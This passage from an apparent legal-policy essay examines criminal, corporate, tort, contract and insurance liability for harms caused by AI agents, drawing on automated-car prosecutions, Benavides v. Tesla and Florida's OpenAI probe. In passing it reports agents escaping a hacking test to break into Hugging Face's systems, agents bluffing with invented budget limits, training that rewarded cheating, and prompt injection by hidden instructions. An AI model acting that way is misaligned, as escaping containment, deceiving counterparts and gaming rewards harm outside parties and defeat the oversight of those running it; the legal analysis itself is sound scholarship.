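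A court would probably hesitate to read these laws so literally. Their lists of explosions and floods suggest physical destruction, and a defendant could cite *McBoyle*. The argument for covering an agent is stronger when the harm is more physical. An agent that opened a dam would have caused a flood, which is on Pennsylvania's list. Maine's offense, in the text on FindLaw, extends to forces that are "dangerous to human life and difficult to confine". Some agents fit that description, but the legislature was listing things like poison and bacteria.

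### Whom prosecutors charged when automated cars killed people

Prosecutors have had to decide whom to charge over deaths involving automated driving, and the people they charged were the ones behind the wheel.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state charged the distracted backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and they did not charge its engineers either.

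In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his car left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. California charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an automated system and protect the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. The Uber case gives this argument some support. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving,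 and had cut the crew from two people to one. A lapse was fairly predictable with one person doing such routine monitoring.

Vasquez's main job was to watch the road, and the investigators concluded that she would probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. Riad was driving a car whose maker told drivers to stay alert. Criminal law does not divide guilt into shares, so a company's mistakes do not excuse a driver's. Even when a prosecutor can prove what a driver was doing, they may be unable to prove that any particular engineer knew of the danger.

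That answers the claim that the drivers were innocent, but not the complaint that nobody else was held responsible for decisions that made the crash more likely. The same could easily happen with AI agents. If someone had died because of OpenAI's escaped agents, the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test in June would be easier to investigate than whoever decided to run it without the usual safeguards. The on-call staff, though, might have had only minutes to decide, while the others had weeks. A supervisor who had no realistic chance to understand or stop an agent should have a defense, much as British law now protects the person in the driver's seat while a car is driving itself.

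### Should careless containment be a crime?

In 2018 a Singapore government committee reviewing the penal code drafted two general offenses for computer programs. One would punish people who made, altered or used a program so rashly or negligently that it endangered life or safety. The other would apply to anyone with lawful authority over a program that was likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public", if they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Each would carry a maximum sentence of a year in prison. The proposal is far too broad as drafted, since a program that sends too many emails could annoy the public. The committee worried that being the first country with such a law could drive away AI companies.

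Sachoulidou discusses a narrower crime of releasing a learning system without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused a particular harm, which would avoid much of the difficulty with negligence. She also warns that this crime could hold back useful systems and lead to too many people being punished. Hörnle prefers licensing self-learning robots and compensating their victims to punishing people just for developing and marketing the robots.

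Her objection is convincing when nobody has had any warning, but much less so when an agent has already escaped and someone restarts it without finding out why it escaped. A crime limited to that situation would resemble California's rule on dangerous animals, and it could require gross negligence so that engineers would not go to prison for ordinary mistakes. Like negligence liability, though, it could discourage companies from looking for problems, because staff who never looked for escapes could say they knew of none.

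## When a company can be convicted, and whether an AI system could be

In the hospital example, each employee involved might know too little to be guilty, so prosecutors could try charging their employer instead. Companies have been convicted of serious crimes. In 2020 the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. But a company has no mind of its own, so for most crimes a court has to find the guilty mind in someone who works there.

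### Whose guilty mind counts

The American federal rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the railroad itself. Under this criminal version of respondeat superior, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of their employment and at least partly for the company's benefit.

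A company can be convicted for a junior employee's conduct, even if it had forbidden that conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid into a fund to attract conventions. His superiors had told him not to, but the appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction.

Prosecutors can sometimes convict a company without convicting the employee. In *United States v. Hughes Aircraft* (1994), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction even though the jury had acquitted the supervisor tried with it. This helps prosecutors when a crime clearly happened inside a company but the evidence against each individual is weak. Some states make it harder to convict a company. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorized, took part in or recklessly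 tolerated the offense.

English law was traditionally much narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that his mistake did not count as Tesco's, since a branch manager was not part of the company's "directing mind and will".

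Parliament widened the rule through section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The change took effect on December 26, 2023, and makes a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Act's list includes fraud, bribery and money laundering, but not hacking. In February 2025, the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which was drafted to extend the rule to all crimes. By August 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) described the senior-manager test as the general English rule.

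Both countries' rules require a guilty human, as Slabe points out, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager. An employee's seniority makes no difference if nobody at any level had the required mental state, as seems to be true of OpenAI.

The rules work better for crimes of recklessness. If the engineer in the hospital example knew that her agent might kill someone and ran the test anyway, a federal-style rule would make her employer guilty too. English law has a separate offence for deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organized its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management's failings were a substantial part of that breach. Prosecutors do not have to find one manager who was personally guilty. A company could therefore be convicted under the Act if its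 agent killed a patient by shutting down a ventilator, but not if the agent only stole data.

### Warnings spread across several people

American prosecutors have sometimes added together what different employees knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise benefit from doing so.

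The doctrine has clear limits. The bank's crime also had to be willful, and for that the court relied on evidence that particular employees knew about the reporting duty and that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to it. It did not infer willfulness from the combined knowledge of innocent employees. In a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let jurors find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

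The doctrine is most useful when a crime requires only knowledge of certain facts, because different people's knowledge can be combined, but their harmless intentions do not add up to a criminal one. For example, three people who each know one digit of a three-digit code know the whole code between them.

A court that combined what various OpenAI staff had learned by early July could find that the company had ample warning of another escape, but not that it knew its agents were inside Hugging Face, because by OpenAI's account none of its staff realized this until July 20. Combined knowledge would be more useful in a prosecution for recklessness, but the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody consciously took the risk.

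### Executives who did not know

For a few crimes under American law, prosecutors can convict an executive who neither took part in the offense nor knew about it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought, relabeled and resold drugs, and some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about his company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rodents in a warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and found them again after warning the company. Its president, John Park, said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Court upheld the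 conviction.

Under *Park*, the prosecutor must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defense. Penalties are usually light, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

The doctrine could already apply to some uses of AI agents. If a drug company let an agent run its warehouse and the agent shipped contaminated medicine, the company's president could be guilty under food and drug law without knowing about it. This is possible only because Congress did not require a mental state for that offense. The doctrine does not remove a mental state that a statute requires, so prosecutors could not use it to convict OpenAI's executives of intentionally accessing Hugging Face's computers.

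Courts are also reluctant to find such offenses outside areas of regulation such as food, drugs and pollution. According to Slabe, the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare and regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when the penalties and stigma are severe. Congress could create a similar offense for AI safety rules. The case for one is reasonable if the punishment is a small fine, but much weaker if an executive could face years in prison for an AI system's escape that they knew nothing about.

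### Failing to prevent harm

Under British law, a company whose managers are innocent can also be convicted of failing to stop someone acting for it from committing certain crimes. Parliament created such offenses in 2010 for bribery, in 2017 for helping others to evade tax, and in the 2023 Act for fraud. Under section 199 of that Act, in force since September 2025, a large organization is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organization has a defense if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

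As it stands, the fraud offense does not cover AI agents, because it requires a fraud by an associated *person*. If an insurer's AI sales agent began lying to customers without anyone's knowledge, no person would have committed a fraud for the insurer to prevent.

Slabe would adapt the model to require prosecutors to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had both developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offense could cover a laboratory's own tests. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. A trial over the Hugging Face attack would thus focus on the safeguards OpenAI left out rather than on anyone's intent. The offense would not cover the accounting firm, because it deployed its agent but did not develop it.

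The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a simpler solution. When a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, courts would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as they treat an employee's. They would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that these patterns may be hard to prove, and that a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none. The second objection seems stronger, since punishing both equally would give the careful company little credit for its safeguards.

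The main objection to a failure-to-prevent offense is that it punishes ordinary negligence and makes the company prove its innocence. Slabe accepts that in substance it does both. If jurors thought it equally likely that the precautions were reasonable or unreasonable, they would have to convict. That rule is easier to accept for a company than for an engineer, because a company cannot go to prison and it holds the logs, but it is harsh while nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for AI agents. TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea to failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering is also a weaker American precedent than it looks, because that crime requires willfulness.

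There is still something to be said for a criminal offense alongside lawsuits. Hugging Face went into partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, but a prosecutor would not have to wait for the victim. A court could also put a convicted company on probation and make it build a safety program under supervision. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. (The Hawley–Murphy bill has a similar aim but covers only hacking.)

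### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. ChatGPT was working as a chatbot, not an agent, but prosecutors face the same difficulty in finding a guilty mind as they would with an agent.

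Their theory is that OpenAI may have been an accomplice. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. He told the same press conference that his office was in "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

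The comparison identifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because ChatGPT is not a person. Unlike the break-ins, this case involves a human who allegedly committed a crime. But an accomplice generally has to intend the crime to happen, and it would be very hard to show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of Ikner, let alone wanted to help him.

The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, its organizational charts and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for handling dangerous users and whether they ignored warnings. That might support a case about carelessness, but it would not come close to showing that anyone intended a murder. OpenAI's spokeswoman Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy and said the company was not responsible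 for it, Fortune (2026) reported.

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI. In September, CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described the investigation as still ongoing. At the end of that month, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported a new step in the state's separate civil suit and mentioned criminal charges only as a possibility.

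Uthmeier also wants a new law, which suggests that existing law may not be enough. On September 8 he proposed making a company criminally liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime. Courts could fine the company, make it pay victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its business in Florida. The legislature is unlikely to consider the proposal before March. Uthmeier's office did not release the full wording, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Much will depend on whether software can "participate" in a crime that requires intent, and whether a company that took every reasonable precaution has a defense.

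### Inferring intent from how a system works

Courts cannot observe a human defendant's intent directly, so they infer it from behavior. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has always been a practical tool for assigning responsibility, and that courts could sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. Under their approach, five factors would matter: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

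Two experiments support the second factor and, to some extent, the first. In one, an agent had to build a small server with a login system while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and blocked permissions. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the other, pairs of agents held 100 simulated negotiations over a software license, and some agents invented budget limits to get a better price, although nobody had told them to bluff.

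Gervais and Nay argue that treating software as having intentions would not make it a legal person under another name, because responsibility would stay with the humans and companies behind it, the system would gain no rights, and a finding of intent in a tort case would not carry over to a criminal one. This is a good answer, but a more serious difficulty is that some of the factors are not evidence of intent. A system is no more likely to have acted intentionally because its behavior is hard to explain or because it is used in a hospital. Although such factors may justify making a company pay damages, they are poor reasons to convict it.

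Gervais and Nay seem to recognize the danger, because in criminal law they would use the system's behavior as evidence of what humans knew, rather than attribute a guilty mind to the system. A company that deploys an agent in finance or healthcare will find it harder to deny that it was aware of the risk as more research shows that agents work around obstacles. A company that refuses to test its agent might be willfully blind. Gervais and Nay also support narrow offenses of recklessly endangering people by deploying AI, but think criminal law should be a last resort.

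*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses the evidence in more detail. Its framework uses three features of an AI system as indirect evidence of fault by the people who built or used it, without creating a new crime. A diagram traces how each person and system contributed to the harm.

| Feature of the system | Where the evidence is | What it would help to prove | Where the inference can fail |
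|---|---|---|---|
| The goals it pursues | Training rewards, objectives and instructions | Human intent | Training can produce goals that nobody chose |
| The outcomes it predicts | Risk scores and logged warnings | What humans could foresee | Nobody may have read the warning |
| Its safeguards | Filters, tests and human oversight | Whether humans took care | A missing safeguard may show only ordinary negligence |

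This works well when the design reveals a purpose. If a developer rewarded a model for getting around copyright protection, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the reward as direct evidence of intent to infringe. They think a goal such as maximizing engagement at all costs would point to recklessness or negligence instead.

The main objection is that an agent's behavior may be weak evidence of what any human wanted or knew. For example, OpenAI's training accidentally rewarded cheating, but that does not prove that anyone there wanted the agents to cheat. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers should answer for risks described in their training data. This goes too far for criminal law, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every crime, and its developer could hardly ever claim not to have foreseen one. The framework should help claimants prove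 negligence, but it cannot establish intent if no human had any.

### Punishing the AI system

If no human or company is guilty, a legislature could in theory allow courts to convict the AI system. In 2010, the scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed direct criminal liability for AI. The punishment might be to delete the system, retrain it or take it out of use.

Abbott and Sarch were fairly sympathetic to the idea of convicting an AI system but rejected it. They thought a conviction could publicly condemn the wrong done to a victim, and might make developers and owners more careful, since they would lose something valuable. They did not think the lack of a guilty mind ruled it out, because the law already punishes companies and some crimes require no mental state. But they concluded that the drawbacks, including the risk of moving toward rights for AI systems, outweighed the benefits. They preferred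 modest changes to the criminal law for humans and wider civil liability, and suggested making a particular person responsible for an AI system in advance.

Critics doubt that an AI system can deserve punishment. Gervais and Nay argue that it cannot be blamed in a morally meaningful way, and that the developer or deployer would end up paying any financial penalty anyway. Companies also lack feelings, but when one is convicted, its shareholders may lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. The only such people behind an AI system are those a court could hold responsible directly.

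Whether punishment could deter an AI agent is more debatable, because a capable agent might change its plans if it expected a court to shut it down. But the threat would work only if the agent cared about being shut down, and making it care could make it harder to control. It would be safer for the developer to train the agent not to commit crimes.

It is also unclear what a court would be punishing if it convicted an AI system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model and of a commercial model that customers were using for lawful work. Deleting the agents would achieve nothing if OpenAI could start new copies the next day, and deleting the commercial model would mainly hurt the customers using it. If a court convicted OpenAI, it might order the company to withdraw a dangerous model as part of the sentence, without convicting the model.

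## Dividing the loss: shared fault, contracts and insurance

Convicting a company does not by itself repay the people its agent harmed. Suppose the accounting firm's supplier sues instead, and a jury finds both the firm and the developer careless. The court must then divide the $400,000 loss between them, and its method matters most when one of them has no money.

### Two ways to divide damages

Under comparative fault, jurors assign a percentage of the blame to each responsible party, including the claimant if it was also careless. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full award from any one defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution.

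Suppose the jurors put 70% of the blame on the developer, whose agent was prone to breaking rules, and 30% on the firm, which gave the agent open internet access.

| Rule | Is the developer solvent? | Firm pays in the end | Developer pays in the end | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Yes | $120,000 | $280,000 | $0 |
| Several | No | $120,000 | $0 | $280,000 |
| Joint and several | Yes | $120,000 | $280,000 | $0 |
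| Joint and several | No | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Several liability and joint and several liability give the same result unless the developer goes bankrupt. If it does, several liability leaves most of the loss with the supplier, which did nothing wrong, while joint and several liability makes the firm pay more than three times its share. Joint and several liability seems less unfair here, since the firm chose the developer and was itself careless. But under the same rule, a firm that was only 5% to blame could have to pay for the whole loss.

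Some states compromise by spreading an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault. Suppose the supplier had ignored a security warning and was 10% to blame, the firm 30% and the developer 60%. The firm and the supplier would split the developer's unpaid $240,000 three to one. In total, the firm would pay $300,000 and the supplier would bear $100,000.

Where the supplier sues therefore matters. In California, it could collect its full $400,000 from the firm, because the state applies joint and several liability to economic losses. California applies several liability to harms such as pain and suffering. Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability. English law keeps it, and so does the EU's new product liability directive when more than one company is liable for the same damage.

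Defendants also try to blame people who are not in court. If an anonymous attacker tricked the agent with a hidden instruction, jurors in some states could put 80% of the blame on the attacker. Under several liability, the supplier would then collect only $80,000. The third Restatement instead makes a defendant who should have guarded against a deliberate wrong pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. This rule is sensible for prompt injection because a company could otherwise escape most of its liability by blaming the attack it failed to prevent.

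### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury has divided the blame between the maker of an automated system and its user. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

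In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the victims, but the jurors could still assign him a share.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | About $129 million |
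| Tesla's 33%, owed to Benavides's estate | $19.47 million |
| Tesla's 33%, owed to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | $242.57 million |

Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have owed nearly all of the $129 million as well as the punitive damages. Even without that rule, the verdict cost Tesla more than the $60 million settlement that, according to Fortune (2025), it had refused before the trial.

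The victims argued that Tesla should have built the car to prevent the kind of misuse that killed Benavides. One of their lawyers, quoted by DW, said Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The victims also wanted a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

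Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is still pending. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, 2026).

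Part of the dispute is about how comparative fault affects punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times its own share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. A court that accepted this argument would cut the $200 million punitive award by about $72 million. If the cap were instead three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the award would fall below it. So if the cap depends on a company's share of the blame, a small share can reduce its punitive damages as well as its compensatory ones.

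The verdict is useful to people harmed by AI agents because it shows that a user's obvious carelessness does not necessarily excuse the company that built the system. A developer that knows its agent is safe only for certain tasks, but lets customers use it for anything, is in a position much like Tesla's. The percentages are a poor guide to such cases, because McGee was supposed to be watching the road, while many businesses buy agents to work unsupervised. A jury might well assign the developer of an unsupervised agent more than a third of the blame.

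### What developers' contracts say

The percentages of fault that a jury assigns determine who owes the supplier. The contract between the firm and the developer can then change who bears the loss between the two of them.

Contracts divide the loss mainly through caps and indemnities. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, often including their legal costs. OpenAI and Anthropic use both.

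OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, specifically cover agents, including the personal agents it calls dots. Users are responsible for what these agents do and share on their behalf, for supervising them appropriately and for any purchases they make. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no separate clause on agents, but they make a business customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review what the model produces.

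The OpenAI entries on caps and indemnities below come from its May 2025 business agreement, which OpenAI has since replaced with one dated January 1, 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the newer version still caps liability at 12 months' fees.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most a business customer can recover? | Its last 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct or an indemnity | Its last 12 months' fees, except under an indemnity |
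| Which outsiders' claims does the developer cover? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Which outsiders' claims must the customer cover? | Claims related to the customer's own applications, its inputs and outputs, or use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs and data, or use that breaks certain rules |
| What about beta services? | No indemnity and, in the 2025 agreement, no liability at all | No indemnity, and a cap of $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |

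Neither developer promises to protect a customer whose agent breaks into someone's server. Anthropic's liability cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, and its terms exclude compensation for lost data and lost revenue. A business that lost its production database, as PocketOS did, would get little from a claim under terms like these. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the beta cap, which could matter a lot because companies often release new agent features as previews.

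### Why the supplier can ignore the contract and the firm cannot

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The accounting firm accepted the developer's terms when it signed up, but the supplier never saw them, so the cap doesn't stop it from suing the developer for the full $400,000. The supplier can't use the contract to its own advantage either. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, expressly denies outsiders any rights under it.

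Suppose the firm pays the supplier the full $400,000 under joint and several liability, then asks a solvent developer to contribute $280,000. If the firm paid the developer $30,000 in fees over the past year, the developer will argue that it owes no more than that. If that argument succeeds, the firm would bear $370,000 of a loss for which it was 30% to blame.

An indemnity could leave the firm even worse off. The firm's instruction to match invoices is an input, so the developer might argue that the supplier's lawsuit is "related to" that input and demand that the firm cover the developer's share too. If that argument succeeded, the firm would pay the whole $400,000, and perhaps the developer's legal fees. The cap wouldn't protect the firm, because neither company's cap applies to indemnities.

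The firm has reasonable answers to the indemnity claim. It gave a harmless instruction, and the supplier is really complaining about how the model behaved. Both contracts generally apply California law to American customers, and California courts are reluctant to read a broadly worded indemnity as covering the other party's active negligence unless it clearly says so. Anthropic's indemnities also do not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the protected party's own violation of law or breach of the agreement.

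The cap is harder to avoid. California does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or willful wrongdoing, but courts often enforce limits on liability for ordinary negligence between businesses. Since nobody at the developer wanted the break-in, the firm would probably have to prove gross negligence or find another exception.

A bank spending millions of dollars on agents can negotiate these terms, but a ten-person accounting firm usually has to accept them as written and is less able to survive a large judgment. Some cap is arguably fair, since a developer charging $30,000 cannot sensibly guarantee every transaction its agent handles. But the cap applies even when the developer was better placed than the customer to prevent the harm.

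### What ordinary insurance covers

The firm will probably contact its insurers next. A small business often has several policies, each written for a different kind of accident.

A general liability policy covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property that the business accidentally causes, along with certain other wrongs such as defamation. It might pay if an agent drove a forklift into a visitor. But the standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property, so the policy probably would not cover the supplier's corrupted records. The victim of a break-in faces a similar problem in negligence law.

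A professional liability policy covers financial losses caused by mistakes in professional work. Many of these policies cover only services performed for clients, and the supplier is not the firm's client.

Much cyber insurance covers the policyholder's own costs after an attack, such as hiring investigators, restoring data and replacing lost income. The liability part usually covers claims that the policyholder's poor security exposed other people's data or spread malicious code. The supplier instead complains that the firm's own software, running with the firm's permission, attacked someone else. Whether the policy covers that depends on its exact wording.

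The supplier may do better with its own cyber policy, since to its insurer the break-in looks much like any other hack. After paying, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). If Hugging Face has such a policy, its insurer could eventually sue OpenAI even if Hugging Face prefers not to. The insurer would have fewer business reasons to hold back but would face the same legal obstacles.

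### Exclusions for AI

Most older policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an accident involving an agent if the policy would have covered the same accident without the agent. Insurers have started to remove this unintended coverage.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for injury and damage arising out of generative AI, defined as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent that writes its own commands would almost certainly fit that definition. The exclusion makes little difference to victims of break-ins, because general liability insurance seldom helped them anyway, but it could matter much more to someone whom an agent physically injures.

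The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for some professional and management liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could apply even if the agent played only a minor part, such as drafting one paragraph of a faulty report. Late in 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its own.

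Insurers' reluctance to cover AI risks is a problem for those who want liability to make AI safer. A firm may not learn that its policy excludes AI losses until it makes a claim, and its promise to cover the developer's losses is worth little without insurance.

### Policies written for agents

Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the system before insuring it. A company might be able to claim if its chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

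The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they supported a laboratory, now known as UL, that tested electrical equipment. An insurer can charge less to cover an agent that has passed an audit, which gives the developer a reason to improve it before anyone is hurt.

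Policies like Armilla's suit ordinary mistakes better than break-ins. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% is easy to measure, but an agent could match every invoice correctly and still break into a supplier's systems while doing it. A business buying insurance for an agent should check that the policy covers outsiders' financial losses and unauthorized actions, as well as errors in the agent's work.

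### Can insurers price the risk?

An insurer needs to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. This is hard for agents because they are new, few companies publish their accidents, and a developer can replace the underlying model before the insurer has a year of data. Insurers began selling cyber coverage with very little data, and they can manage the difficulties with agents by keeping coverage limits low and changing prices at renewal.

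The harder problem is that many agents may fail at once. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $400,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $40 million, and would very rarely see more than 130. Now suppose that all the firms use the same model, and that the whole risk comes from a 1% chance each year that a bad update makes every agent misbehave. The average annual cost is still $40 million, but the insurer would owe nothing in most years and $4 billion in a year with a bad update.

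An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company whose agent went wrong, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. Something similar has happened with ordinary software, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

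Developers are therefore harder to insure than their customers. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. Coverage of $300 million would easily pay for the damage in the invoice example, but only for a small part of the damage if a commercial model attacked thousands of businesses in one night.

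So insurers can probably price an invoice agent's routine errors, at least roughly. They have much less basis for pricing an agent's escape from a hacking test, because few cases are known and the worst possible outcome is far more damaging than any of them.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Companies can be judgment-proof too, meaning they have less money than they owe. If the accounting firm has assets of $100,000, the supplier cannot collect $400,000 from it under any rule of apportionment. A large company can also run a risky activity through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

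Such a company has too little reason to be careful, like the developer in Ramakrishnan's example that chose the basic safety program. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that the company also has too much reason to engage in the activity at all, because other people bear part of the activity's cost.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. California requires a company that wants to test self-driving cars on public roads to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. A legislature could require the same of any company that tests hacking agents. Unlike a promise from the developer, a liability policy can still pay victims after the policyholder goes bankrupt. In the invoice example, such a policy could cover the missing $280,000.

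Nuclear power shows how to insure a much larger risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. The biggest AI developers could pool their risks in a similar way, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. But the act also caps the industry's total liability, so victims have a more reliable source of money but can collect only up to that cap.

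A minimum capital requirement is a simpler remedy. A developer would have to hold a certain amount of money before it could train or run a dangerous model, so that it always had something to lose. This avoids depending on insurers, but it ties up money and favors large companies, even careless ones. It would exclude a university laboratory with a small budget, however careful it was.

Under compulsory insurance, an insurer that cannot tell how careful a company is will charge careful and careless companies much the same, and a company with full coverage has less reason to spend money on safety. Audits and access to logs would help the insurer judge how careful each company is. Deductibles would also encourage care, because the company would still pay part of every loss.

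Lawmakers would also have to set a minimum amount of coverage and keep it up to date. The federal minimum for most trucking companies has been $750,000 since the 1980s, although medical care now costs far more. If insurers refused to cover frontier developers at any affordable price, a requirement to buy insurance would amount to a ban. A ban might be right for a few extremely dangerous tests, but a legislature should decide that openly instead of leaving it to underwriters.

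Weil's idea of requiring more insurance for more dangerous models would help here, since a firm using an ordinary agent to sort invoices might need only a modest policy.

### When nobody can be found

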